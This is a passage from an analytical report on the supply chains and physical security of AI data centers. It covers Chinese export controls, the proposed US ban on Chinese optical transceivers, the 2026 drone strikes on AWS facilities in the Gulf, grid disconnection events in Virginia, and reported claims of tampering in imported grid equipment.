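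The control has helped China's own industry. AXT needs no export permit to sell an indium phosphide wafer to a Chinese laser maker, and by mid-2026 China accounted for more than half of AXT's revenue. In August 2025 a Chinese laboratory and a subsidiary of Yunnan Germanium announced a process for making six-inch wafers, which yield more lasers than the smaller wafers Chinese firms had made before. Yunnan Germanium plans to triple its output. Huxiu presents this as a triumph, although it concedes that indium phosphide brings in only about 13% of Yunnan Germanium's revenue.

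But Chinese transceiver makers depend on lasers from American and Japanese firms, which need the same indium phosphide wafers. Zhou says China both imposes the restriction and is among those harmed by it. A complete ban on indium phosphide exports would soon reduce China's transceiver exports too.

### Where supply did stop

Buyers of rare-earth magnets, which go into electric motors, had neither scrap nor other suppliers to turn to when China restricted exports. China makes 90% of these magnets. In April 2025, after another round of American tariffs, it required export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them, and it approved only an estimated quarter of applications over the next three months. Ford temporarily shut a plant in Chicago. Factories in Europe and Japan also stopped, according to the commission, although these American allies had not imposed the tariffs.

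The magnet restriction gave Beijing more leverage than the gallium ban did. Gallium users needed about 19 tons a year and could draw on scrap and stocks. They also had 16 months between the first licensing rules and the ban. Magnet buyers had little warning, and many held only a few months' supply.

### What China has left alone

The commission's table of Chinese export controls from 2023 to October 2025 lists none on finished transformers or optical transceivers. The closest measures were on batteries. China restricted exports of battery technology in July 2025, and in October it announced export licensing for some lithium battery products and for cathode and anode materials. The Busan truce paused many of that year's measures within weeks, so nobody has seen how American data centers would cope if battery sales stopped.

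China has also tried to influence foreign makers of finished equipment. Beijing warned South Korean manufacturers of power transformers and batteries that they could face sanctions if they broke the Chinese controls, which cover foreign products that contain restricted Chinese materials. The commission says the Korean firms are under heavy pressure to comply but doubts that companies in other industries would comply.

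One reason for China to leave finished goods alone is the revenue it would lose from a ban. Innolight's American revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about $1.7 billion, more than a hundred times what the United States paid for gallium metal in all of 2025. The commission finds that Beijing has mostly chosen restrictions that cost China little. Exports are also easier to control when few firms produce them. China merged more than a hundred rare-earth producers into a handful of state-controlled groups before it began licensing their exports, whereas hundreds of thousands of small transformers leave the country each year. By that reasoning, transceivers would be easy to control because two firms dominate the fast ones, but banning their export would be among the most expensive restrictions for China.

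### American tariffs on electrical equipment

The United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods in February 2025 and on most of its trading partners in April. A tariff is a weaker test of a chokepoint than a ban, because buyers can pay it and keep importing. Many buyers of Chinese transformers did so in 2025, although some may have rushed shipments to arrive before the rates rose.

Even a 50% tariff on every transformer would add only about 2.5% to what an AI company pays for a data center. It would raise a utility's costs by a much larger percentage, because utilities buy few other things as expensive. A tariff also can't shorten the wait for transformers from factories outside China, so it mostly raises prices overall.

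Tariffs may have affected AI companies more through China's response than through the duties themselves. China answered the February tariffs with export controls on indium phosphide and the April tariffs with export controls on magnets. Neither had much to do with the goods the United States was taxing.

### The proposed ban on Chinese transceivers

The United States objects to Chinese optics because it fears spying and sabotage. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Innolight to its list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. In early August Reuters reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models.

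The FCC can do this because most electronic devices need its authorization before anyone may import or sell them. It refuses to authorize anything on its Covered List, which has recently begun to include whole categories of products as well as particular companies. *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that models already authorized can stay on sale, but any new model or variant needs a new authorization. In July the FCC listed foreign-made power inverters, and China threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. FCC's "Covered List" expansion discriminates against Chinese products* (2026). That month the FCC also voted to bar devices containing key hardware from listed companies such as Huawei, according to CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026).

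The Reuters report alone moved markets. Innolight's shares fell as much as 16% on August 5, and the sell-off across Chinese optics makers came to US$19.1 billion, according to *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off* (Li, 2026). Shares in Coherent, Lumentum and Marvell rose by 8 to 10%, although Lumentum and Marvell sell parts to the Chinese firms that the ban would hurt, as The Next Web observed. Investors in those two companies evidently expected whoever replaced Innolight to need the same parts.

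Beijing announced countermeasures the same day, but it presented them as a response to earlier American restrictions, including a ban on drone imports. It put exports of drones and drone parts to the United States under case-by-case review and barred an American testing firm from doing business in China because it had worked with the FCC. It did not restrict transceivers or anything else that an AI data center needs.

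On August 13 the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, wrote to the FCC asking it not to list transceivers. Microsoft and a few other companies met White House officials within weeks of the first report, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), a Reuters story. Microsoft had 35 American data centers under construction and 134 more planned. The companies argued that a ban would slow construction and so cause the United States to lose its lead over China in AI. The council's general counsel, John Miller, said a ban could nearly halt construction and leave chips that companies had already bought unused.

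Miller's forecast fits a ban on all Chinese transceivers better than the ban under discussion. If the FCC barred only new models, buyers could keep importing the 800-gigabit modules they use now. The harm would come later and more gradually, as data centers moved to faster modules that Chinese firms could no longer sell. Miller also speaks for the buyers, who would pay for the change, while much of the gain would go to Coherent, Lumentum and other American makers.

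Washington has since moved toward a narrower measure. When the FCC updated its equipment rules in September, it left transceivers out, as Lee reported. That month a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced a bill that would keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive government systems but not out of private data centers. In October Morgan Stanley told clients that the administration was considering a ban on modules of 3.2 terabits per second, and two of Reuters' sources confirmed that this threshold was under discussion. Makers don't expect to produce such modules in quantity until 2028, and buyers aren't expected to install them widely until 2029. Such a ban would give American firms about two years' notice, close to the two to three years that equipment vendors thought a rushed American operation would need.

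A ban on a product that nobody yet sells would do little immediate harm to either country, and would work more as industrial policy than as a cut-off. The House committee on China wants the FCC to act sooner and to cover all new models. As of early December 2026, four months after the first report, the FCC had not announced any ban. It has softened a rule before, when it revised its drone ban to allow some models.

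### How far peacetime evidence reaches

These governments all wanted to keep trading, and the losses that restrained them would matter less in a war. The commission thinks China would be likely to block all mineral exports only in a broader conflict, and notes that Germany and Canada both restricted copper exports in the Second World War. A race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might weaken restraint in the same way, because a government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage within a year would not worry much about lost sales at companies such as Innolight.

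China may also be holding back to keep its leverage for later. In a 2020 speech, Xi called for making international production chains more dependent on China, as "a powerful countermeasure and deterrent capability" against foreign supply cut-offs. A government that sees supply this way would not use its best threat in a tariff dispute, so the fact that China has never stopped selling transceivers is weak evidence that it never would.

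The evidence may also overstate how well buyers would adapt in a war. American users of gallium got through 2025 with stocks, scrap from allied countries and some smuggling. In a war, China could cut off Japan and Germany along with the United States, without warning, and police its exports much more harshly. But the American government could ration what remained and give AI projects priority, and data centers already running would need few deliveries.

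Politics has less effect on how long new factories take to build, so peacetime experience is a better guide to that. In 2010 China temporarily cut off rare earths to Japan after ships collided near disputed islands. Japan, which depended on China for more than 90% of its supply, spent about $1.2 billion on new mines, stockpiles, recycling and substitutes. Fifteen years later, it still bought 60% of its rare earths from China.

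## What attacks, accidents and outages have shown

Trade restrictions mostly affect equipment that hasn't been delivered yet, so attacks and accidents are the best evidence on what running data centers depend on, such as power, cooling and network links. Most documented disruptions ended within hours or days. The main exception is the Iranian drone strikes of March 1, 2026, which damaged three Amazon facilities in the Gulf. More than six months later, Amazon still hadn't fully restored service.

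### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides each of its regions into availability zones. These are separate sites with their own power and cooling, so a failure in one should leave the others running. AWS has three zones in the United Arab Emirates and three in Bahrain.

Drone strikes damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain a day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE, and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The company also reported structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from fighting fires (Fortune, *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). Banking, payment and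 delivery services failed across the region (Kahn, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026).

MongoDB, a database company whose customers run on AWS, published a dated log of the outage, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). The table combines this log with AWS's September statement, which Haranas (2026) quotes in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

| Date in 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
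|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Two zones impaired, at least a day to recover | One zone impaired, at least a day to recover |
| March 26 | Two zones still impaired | Customers cannot modify their databases |
| April 1 | Two zones still impaired | Not operational, customers cannot move data out |
| April 30 | Several months to recover | Several months to recover |
| September 15 | AWS cannot restore data held only in one zone | AWS cannot restore data held only in the region |

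Bahrain started with less damage than the UAE but ended up worse off, most likely because the attacks continued. AWS confirmed on March 24 that new drone attacks in the area had disrupted its Bahrain service, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). The evidence for another strike, reported about a week later, is weaker. Reuters' *Amazon's cloud business in Bahrain damaged in Iran strike, FT reports* relays a newspaper account that Amazon had not yet commented on, and Bahrain's government confirmed only a fire at an unnamed company's facility.

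Availability zones protect customers when one site fails. In Bahrain the damage reached several zones, which AWS said was more than its multi-zone services were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reported that by September AWS had "exhausted every option for restoring data and resources" left in Bahrain. AWS was replacing the damaged infrastructure and promised an update in the coming months, but gave no reopening date.

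AWS says most of its UAE customers had resumed work in other regions long before then, using backups or copying data they could still reach. AWS has an interest in saying so, but MongoDB's advice to its own customers supports the claim. MongoDB said customers with copies outside the damaged zones could expect little or no effect, while those whose data was only in Bahrain had no way to recover it.

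MongoDB marked the incident "resolved" on September 3 to tidy its status page, but said in the same entry that the outage was continuing. Anyone compiling outage lengths from such pages would have recorded a false recovery.

### Whether the strikes affected AI training

There is no public report that the strikes interrupted frontier model training. The Gulf regions served mainly local businesses, and the largest training sites are in the United States. The US military ran some intelligence work on AWS, including with Anthropic's Claude, and Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain facility was targeted deliberately for that reason. Kahn reports that AWS declined to comment on the claim and that it is not publicly known whether the strikes disrupted military computing. Even if they did, the military was using a finished model rather than training one.

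Stargate UAE, the closest thing to a frontier site in the area, was still under construction. The campus near Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate, should eventually reach one gigawatt, with the first 200 MW due by the end of 2026. On April 3 an officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy it if the United States bombed Iranian power plants, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Work on the campus was continuing in late June, when DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026) reported that the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz had delayed hardware deliveries to the country. These delays were the war's clearest effect on future AI capacity. The war may also raise the cost of insurance and loans for later sites in the Gulf.

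Public accounts of the war are unreliable and may overstate or understate the damage. Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai on April 2, and Dubai's media office denied it the same day. Iran had reason to exaggerate, but DW notes that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that UAE authorities had repeatedly played down the effects of Iranian strikes.

No publicly known state attack, in the Gulf or elsewhere, has been aimed at a frontier training run. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because runs at this scale are only a few years old and a company that suffered an attack might not disclose it. Even without a known attack of this kind, professionals have become more concerned. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which 61% of professionals called physical security a leading threat to American data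 centers, up from 40% in 2024.

Brookings points out that location matters much less for training than for answering queries, which works best near the users. An AI company can therefore keep its training runs far from a war zone and accept the risk only for its local services.

### When data centers left the Virginia grid

Accidents are more common than attacks, and some involve far more computing capacity. On July 10, 2024, a piece of equipment failed on a transmission line in Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers. The line's protection worked as designed, but the fault caused a series of voltage dips, none longer than a fifteenth of a second. About 1,500 MW of data center load then disconnected from the grid without warning. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, explains why in its *Incident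 Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

Data centers have uninterruptible power supplies that take over the moment grid voltage drops. Many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Others count the dips and, after several in a short time, stay on backup power until staff switch them back. About 1,260 MW of data center load went to backup in this way and didn't return to the grid for hours.

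Nothing in the review suggests that the computers stopped. The problem was on the grid, where power plants were suddenly producing more electricity than customers were using. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settled within about four minutes, and operators had to lower the voltage. NERC found no serious harm but warned that the risk would increase as data centers grew.

On July 22, 2026, after a mechanical failure on a Virginia power line, about 3,800 MW of data centers moved to backup power. It was the largest such event recorded by PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states. Data centers with 2,970 MW of load disconnected first, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's system fell by only 3,779 MW, perhaps because other demand rose or some sites had already returned. PJM restored the balance between supply and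 demand in nine minutes, within the 30-minute limit. An event in February 2025 involved about 1,500 MW, so the largest loss more than doubled in less than two years.

A single training site could soon cause a loss as large as the one in 2024. That event involved about 60 separate connection points of 2 to 85 MW each, according to *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), or 25 MW on average. Colossus 2 probably needs as much power at full load as all 60 combined.

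The Virginia data centers kept running because they had generators for their whole load, which the largest AI sites increasingly lack. Batteries at those AI sites can cover a power dip lasting a fraction of a second, but if a site then stays off the grid for two hours without enough generators, its training run stops. With the lost work and the restart, the run would finish about five hours late.

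PJM thinks the data centers disconnect too readily. Six days before the 2026 event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for large computing loads, with the first due by December 31, 2026. The first phase won't specify how deep a voltage dip a data center must stay connected through. PJM expects rules on that in 2027.

### Cooling failures and cut fiber

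In November 2025 a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data center outside Chicago stopped trading at CME Group, the world's largest futures exchange, for more than ten hours. CyrusOne restored service by restarting some of its chillers and bringing in temporary cooling equipment. CME had a backup site near New York but chose not to move because it first expected the outage to be short. AWS made a far larger misjudgment of the same kind in the Gulf, where its first estimate was at least a day. Owners use these early estimates to decide whether to wait or move.

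Moving to a backup site doesn't always work either. When cooling failed at an Equinix data center in Singapore in October 2023, the banks DBS and Citibank both switched to their backup sites, but technical problems kept them from recovering fully. About 2.5 million payments and cash withdrawals failed before service returned the next day, according to Singapore's central bank.

Neither site was training a frontier model. Chips in a training hall would slow or shut down within minutes, but the run could resume from a checkpoint, and no customer payments would be delayed.

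A fiber cut usually reduces capacity without ending service. In July 2023 a storm cut one of the four fiber routes between Microsoft's data centers in the Netherlands. The other three became congested, and connections were dropped or delayed for almost nine hours, according to Microsoft's incident review. A training run split between two sites would also slow down. If the sites normally swap gradients in one second and lose a quarter of their link capacity, the swap would take 1.33 seconds, unless the owner has installed spare capacity.

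Cuts to undersea cables can take much longer to repair. Ships need weeks to reach a break, and in the Red Sea, where several cables failed in February 2024, repairs took months because of the conflict in Yemen. Kahn counts 17 cables through that sea, which carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. Carriers rerouted traffic during the repairs. Such cuts wouldn't affect an American training run, since its sites connect over land.

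Some of the best-known outages are poor evidence about equipment. In October 2025, a software fault at an AWS site in Northern Virginia disrupted banking, logistics and government services. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* opens with this outage and treats it as a warning about transformers, copper and optics, but spare transformers would not have shortened it.

### Attacks on power grids

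Attacks on electricity grids have a longer history than attacks on data centers. These are four of the best-documented cases outside a full-scale war.

| Attack | What stopped | How long | How service returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation near San Jose, California, April 2013 | Nothing for customers, but 17 transformers damaged | 27 days of repairs | Utility rerouted power at once |
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 (cyberattack) | Power to about 225,000 customers | Up to six hours | Crews switched equipment back on by hand |
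| Kyiv, December 2016 (cyberattack) | Power to about a fifth of the city | About an hour | Crews switched equipment back on by hand |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | Power to about 45,000 customers | Up to four days | Utility repaired or replaced equipment |

Power returned within hours after both cyberattacks because the heavy equipment survived and crews only had to switch it back on. Repairs to damaged equipment took days or weeks. In California, customers hardly noticed because the grid had other routes for the power.

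Russia began a missile and drone campaign against the Ukrainian grid in October 2022. By the following spring it had damaged or destroyed 42 of the 94 most important high-voltage transformers in government-held territory, according to an assessment by the UN Development Programme and the World Bank. Ukraine still resumed electricity exports in April 2023, without having replaced all 42. Demand had fallen sharply since the invasion and fell again as the weather warmed, while repair crews patched damaged units and used up stocks of spares.

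Foreign help to Ukraine came mostly as existing equipment, since new units would have taken too long. Lithuania sent transformers it was removing from its own grid. They were suitable because both countries inherited the Soviet 330-kilovolt standard, which most of Western Europe doesn't use. Each weighed close to 200 tons, so even a donated unit took a long time to arrive.

Repair became harder once Ukraine lost power plants as well as substations. Strikes in the spring of 2024 took out about 9 GW of generating capacity, roughly half of the previous winter's peak demand, and rolling blackouts followed that summer. A country can borrow a transformer, but the closest equivalent for a large power plant is importing electricity, which is limited by the capacity of its cross-border lines.

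Ukraine's experience is a poor guide to how a data center would fare. A national grid has hundreds of substations and can serve some customers while others go without power. A training site may have one main grid connection, so damage that would remove a small part of a country's supply could cut off all of the site's grid power.

### How large a blackout would have to be

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* that a cyberattack on the US grid would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of economic damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

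A hundred million people without power for 168 hours is 16.8 billion person-hours. The 2015 outage in Ukraine, counted as 225,000 customers without power for six hours, comes to 1.35 million customer-hours, a ratio of about 12,000 to one. Counting two or three people per customer would cut the ratio to around 5,000, and counting the shorter outages that many customers had would raise it again.

The $100 billion cost also looks reasonable. Over 700 million person-days, it comes to about $140 per person per day. The North American blackout of August 2003 affected some 50 million people, most of them for a day or two, so at this rate it would have cost $7 billion to $14 billion. The official American estimate was $4 billion to $10 billion.

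GovAI's researchers found no single technical obstacle that protects the grid from such an attack. The constraint is organizational, because attackers would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. The strongest states may already be able to do this, but fear of retaliation seems to hold them back outside open conflict. The researchers therefore think this scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards on AI models. They suggest a threshold of $10 billion in damage may be more useful, because attacks of that size appear qualitatively easier. The accidental 2003 blackout cost about that much.

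The estimate is reassuring about national blackouts, but it is weak evidence that a particular training site is safe. If a week-long blackout left a site undamaged, a training run there would finish about a week late, and a site with its own gas plant might not stop at all. But a state that wanted to delay one company's run would not need to cut off power to 100 million people.

### What makes recovery faster or slower

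Spare parts make the biggest difference when equipment is destroyed. With a spare on site, as in the design by Challa and colleagues, a single failure does not interrupt operations. In a 2012 trial, the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners moved three specially built spare transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them running in under a week. New ones ordered today would take two and a half years on average. American utilities also share spares through industry programs, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute wants a national reserve of key grid components.

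A spare costs far less than a year's delay, but it comes from the same fully booked factories as other orders. A company that ordered one now probably wouldn't receive it until 2029, and every unit bought for a reserve would leave one fewer for utilities and data centers.

Backup power covers most outages, which last hours or days, but not months without a grid connection. On-site gas turbines can power a site for that long if they and their gas supply survive whatever cut the connection.

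The quickest remedy in the Gulf was to move work elsewhere. Ukraine did the same under missile attack, moving intelligence and targeting data to the cloud, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Both cases involved data and ordinary software, which can restart on a modest number of servers in another country. A company can move a frontier run's checkpoint almost as easily, but it then needs tens of thousands of free chips to resume training. Justin Copie, who runs a company that sells AWS services, told Haranas that computing capacity is scarce. Few companies could continue a frontier run at full speed after losing their largest site without stopping other work.

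Recovery is slowest when attacks continue. The Bahrain region might have returned to service in weeks if it had been struck only once, and Ukraine's engineers have repaired some substations several times. Fire and water can also ruin servers in a hall that the strike itself barely damaged, so the owner has to replace chips as well as electrical equipment.

TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which warned that China would probably delay the parts needed to repair American data centers after an attack, especially if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. Gladstone assumes that China makes most generators, transformers and other critical parts. That is roughly true of small transformers and batteries, but not of heavy equipment. American buyers could get most heavy equipment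 from allied countries, though only after a long wait. They would also struggle to prove that China was withholding parts, because buyers already wait years for a transformer and another six months would look like an ordinary delay.

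## Evidence of tampering in imported equipment

Nobody has published an inspection that found deliberate tampering in imported power, cooling or network equipment at an American data center or on the American grid. The public record consists of one inspection with secret results, an anonymous report of undocumented devices, some redacted claims, and several well-documented break-ins that didn't involve altered hardware.

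| Case | What is established | What people have alleged | What nobody has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made transformer, 2019 | The US government sent it to a national laboratory | Hidden hardware gave China remote control | The laboratory's results |
| Chinese inverters and batteries, 2025 | Makers don't always disclose what their devices can do | Hidden radios could bypass firewalls | Makers, models and numbers |
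| Gladstone AI's report, 2025 | Some replacement parts take years to arrive | Most substations contain Chinese parts usable for sabotage | The details, which the authors redacted |
| Chinese optical transceivers, 2026 | Chinese firms make about two thirds of them | They could steal data, spread malware or stop a data center | Any breach |
| Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group | Long-lasting break-ins to infrastructure networks | The aim is sabotage in a future conflict | Most victims' names |

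### The transformer that went to Sandia

In September 2017 the Western Area Power Administration (WAPA), a federal agency that sells electricity from government dams, ordered a 250-ton transformer from the Chinese company Jiangsu Huapeng (JSHP) for a substation at Ault, Colorado. Before the ship carrying it reached Houston in August 2019, WAPA told JSHP not to deliver or install the unit and said it would not buy a warranty. WAPA then took the transformer to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. About a month later it awarded a $6.1 million contract, without competition, for a replacement and two other pieces of equipment. Vice's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250-Ton Chinese Power Transformer* reconstructed these events from contract records and interviews. WAPA's chief executive told Vice that the unit's fate was protected infrastructure information.

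News that the federal government had taken a transformer for inspection came out in late May 2020, four weeks after President Trump signed an executive order on grid equipment. The order told the Energy Department to identify suppliers in hostile countries whose products utilities should not buy. Behr and Vasquez (2020) reported in *Trump's grid order blindsides electricity sector* that nobody had consulted the council through which utilities and security officials share warnings. They also questioned the word "seizure", which the press had used. The Western Area Power Administration (WAPA) is part of the Energy Department and had paid for the transformer in full, so the government was inspecting its own property.

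Some people say the inspectors found evidence of tampering. SecurityInfoWatch's *The U.S. electric industry is not responding to cyber-vulnerable Chinese equipment* states that the order responded to hardware backdoors in another Chinese transformer, already in service, and that Sandia's results are classified. Latham Saddler, a former National Security Council official, said in a July 2021 interview that hardware in the transformer would have let someone in China switch it off. Mabee (2021), a campaigner for stricter grid security, cites the interview in a complaint to federal regulators. Saddler's former post might have given him access to such information, but he was running for the Senate when he gave the interview and offered no evidence.

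Robert M. Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos and advised the Energy Department, examined the backdoor claim with colleagues in July 2020. They gave it a credibility score of zero because the person making it had no evidence or firsthand knowledge. JSHP denied the claim and said that none of its 7,000 large transformers had ever had a cybersecurity incident.

Two other facts make a backdoor less likely. Bardin (2021) wrote in a comment to the Energy Department that a large Chinese-made transformer was running at Ault in May 2021. A federal agency would probably not have kept it in service after finding a backdoor in a similar unit, unless it had first removed the suspect electronics. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials suspected a device that monitors the transformer's insulating oil. JSHP's representative said that the electronic accessories came from American and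 British makers, as WAPA had specified. If the monitor was faulty or altered, that could have happened outside the Chinese factory.

The Biden administration suspended the order in January 2021. By then more than 200 Chinese transformers had entered the American energy sector in a decade, according to an Energy Department counterintelligence official whom Mabee quotes. No public report describes tampering in any of them. Control Global's *DNI identifies Chinese transformers as cyber vulnerable risks* quotes a 2021 National Intelligence Council statement that Chinese dominance in advanced grid components "creates cyber vulnerability risks". The statement describes a risk, which is compatible with the inspectors having found nothing.

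### Undocumented radios in inverters and batteries

Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* (May 2025) caused wider alarm. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. Two unnamed people told Reuters that American experts who take apart grid equipment had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. One of them said the experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months.

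The sources would not name the makers or give the number of devices, and Reuters couldn't find out how many units the experts had examined, so the share of examined units that contained them is unknown. The Watch, a magazine for military and security professionals, reprinted the full story, in which an Energy Department spokesperson said makers often fail to document what their products can do and that the undisclosed functions "may not have malicious intent". The Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to smear China's infrastructure.

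In *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025), the trade magazine pv magazine said it could not verify the Reuters story. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo". His doubts deserve some weight because he is a well-known security researcher who has warned about compromised hardware for years.

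Benich, Stewart and Krejsa accept in the Carnegie Mellon paper *Electrotech Moneyball* that undocumented radios have turned up repeatedly in Chinese products, including port cranes. They think careless inventory management is a likelier cause than spying. A factory that uses one circuit board in many products could easily ship radios that the paperwork omits. But even a radio that nobody planted for spying gives an intruder a way in, and Beijing could use it because China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to cooperate with the intelligence services.

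Nobody has publicly documented such an attack. DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) reports no known case in which someone used Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid, although Chinese makers supplied the inverters for more than 220 GW of Europe's solar capacity. Experts told Reuters that control over 3 to 4 GW would be enough to cause widespread disruption in Europe. The head of the European Solar Manufacturing Council, whose members compete with the Chinese makers, told DW it would take about 10 GW. The Virginia event of July 2026 suggests that the lower estimate is too low, since PJM coped with a sudden loss of about 3.8 GW of demand. But losing supply is a different problem from losing demand, and an attacker could choose a day when the grid was already short of power.

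In May 2026 the European Commission stopped EU funds from paying for Chinese inverters. Member states can still buy them with their own money, and those already installed can stay.

### Volt Typhoon came in through the network

China's interest in American infrastructure is much better documented than any tampering with imported equipment. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that Microsoft named in 2023, broke into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organizations. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies said the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. It took little of the information that spies usually want and tried to reach the systems that control physical equipment. Benich and colleagues, like the agencies, read this as preparation for sabotage in a crisis, most likely over Taiwan.

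None of the public accounts of Volt Typhoon involves hardware altered at the factory. The group hid its traffic by routing it through hundreds of small-office routers, mostly models from two American brands, Cisco and Netgear, that no longer received security updates. When the FCC barred new foreign-made consumer routers in March 2026, the official justification cited Volt Typhoon as one example, according to Morrison Foerster. Restricting where new routers are made would not have fixed the outdated ones the group used.

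Other attacks on electricity systems fit the same pattern. In December 2025 hackers directed by the Russian state attacked more than thirty facilities connected to the Polish grid, targeting control and remote-management equipment through the network. Benich and colleagues call it the first documented attack of its kind on many small power sites at once. In the best-known compromise of a supplier, in 2020, Russian hackers slipped malicious code into a software update from SolarWinds, an American company, which then delivered it to thousands of customers, including government agencies.

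A state that can break in through the network has less reason to tamper with equipment in the factory, because a single discovery could ruin a national export industry. But tampering can go unproven for decades. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and sold weakened machines to more than a hundred governments. Public proof came only in 2020. The lack of a published case is therefore some evidence that tampering with imported equipment is rare, but it doesn't rule out tampering with equipment sent to a few well-chosen targets.

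### Gladstone AI's redacted claims

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, April 2025) makes the strongest public claims about sabotage of AI data centers. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government. They interviewed more than a hundred specialists and visited one data center in November 2024 with former special forces operators. They redacted many passages because the details might help an attacker.

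Harris and Harris write that the "overwhelming majority" of transformer substations contain Chinese components that could serve as backdoors for sabotage. It is easy to believe that most contain Chinese components, since China supplies over half of American imports of low-voltage transformers and many small parts. But Harris and Harris give no count of substations and don't say which components they mean. A steel core and a controller made in China would both count as Chinese components, but only the controller could receive a command. They add that people are "known" to have installed backdoor electronics in Chinese-made transformers. Their source is a story from CBN, a Christian television network, that is probably based on the Sandia case.

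Harris and Harris's most quoted claim is about a physical strike, not tampering. One former operator estimated that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of the data center. Asked how long repairs would take, the site's security chief answered, "A year? Six months at least." Harris and Harris conclude that a strike costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months.

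Readers cannot check the cost, because the method is redacted. The length of the outage is plausible for a site with no spare, given current waits for heavy equipment. Amazon's Bahrain region was still down more than six months after the March strikes. A site with a spare would recover much sooner. Harris and Harris also say that simple, cheap additions would block the lowest-cost version of the attack, which news coverage mostly left out.

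The brothers told TIME that the unredacted report had circulated in the White House, which did not respond to TIME's request for comment. They also described an attempted attack on an unnamed component that, if successful, would have shut down a data center for months. They did not publicly name the company or the attacker, so the story can't count as a documented incident.

### The case against Chinese transceivers

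Officials want to keep new Chinese transceivers out of American data centers because the modules might let Chinese firms steal data, install malware or disrupt service, according to Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026). Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told Reuters that the modules "definitely pose a risk". China's embassy asked Washington to stop smearing Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech*. Innolight disputes its place on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to the Chinese military, according to Electronics360.

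Fusion Worldwide's *Chinese Optical Transceiver Ban* says that nobody has publicly reported a confirmed case in which a Chinese transceiver supplier gained access to data. Fusion Worldwide distributes electronic parts and its blog is a weak source, but the officials' reported reasons for restricting the modules also describe what the modules could do and cite no incident. 凤凰网's *微软等科技企业反对限制中国光收发器* (2026), a Chinese account of Reuters' reporting, still gave the same rationale in mid-November 2026.

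The design of the proposed ban also suggests that officials do not know of any compromised modules. A ban on new models, or only on the 3.2-terabit modules that nobody yet sells, would leave millions of Chinese modules running in American data centers. Officials who knew that some were compromised would have a strong reason to remove them. The better argument for the ban is timing. Removing Huawei's equipment from American networks took years and a great deal of money, and officials hope to act on transceivers before buyers depend on the next generation.

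Claims of tampering with data center hardware can persist for years without proof. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on server boards made by Supermicro, an American company. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

### Why a transformer offers less to an intruder

How much remote compromise could achieve depends on how far software controls the equipment. In a conventional transformer, the ratio between the turns of wire in two coils sets the voltage:

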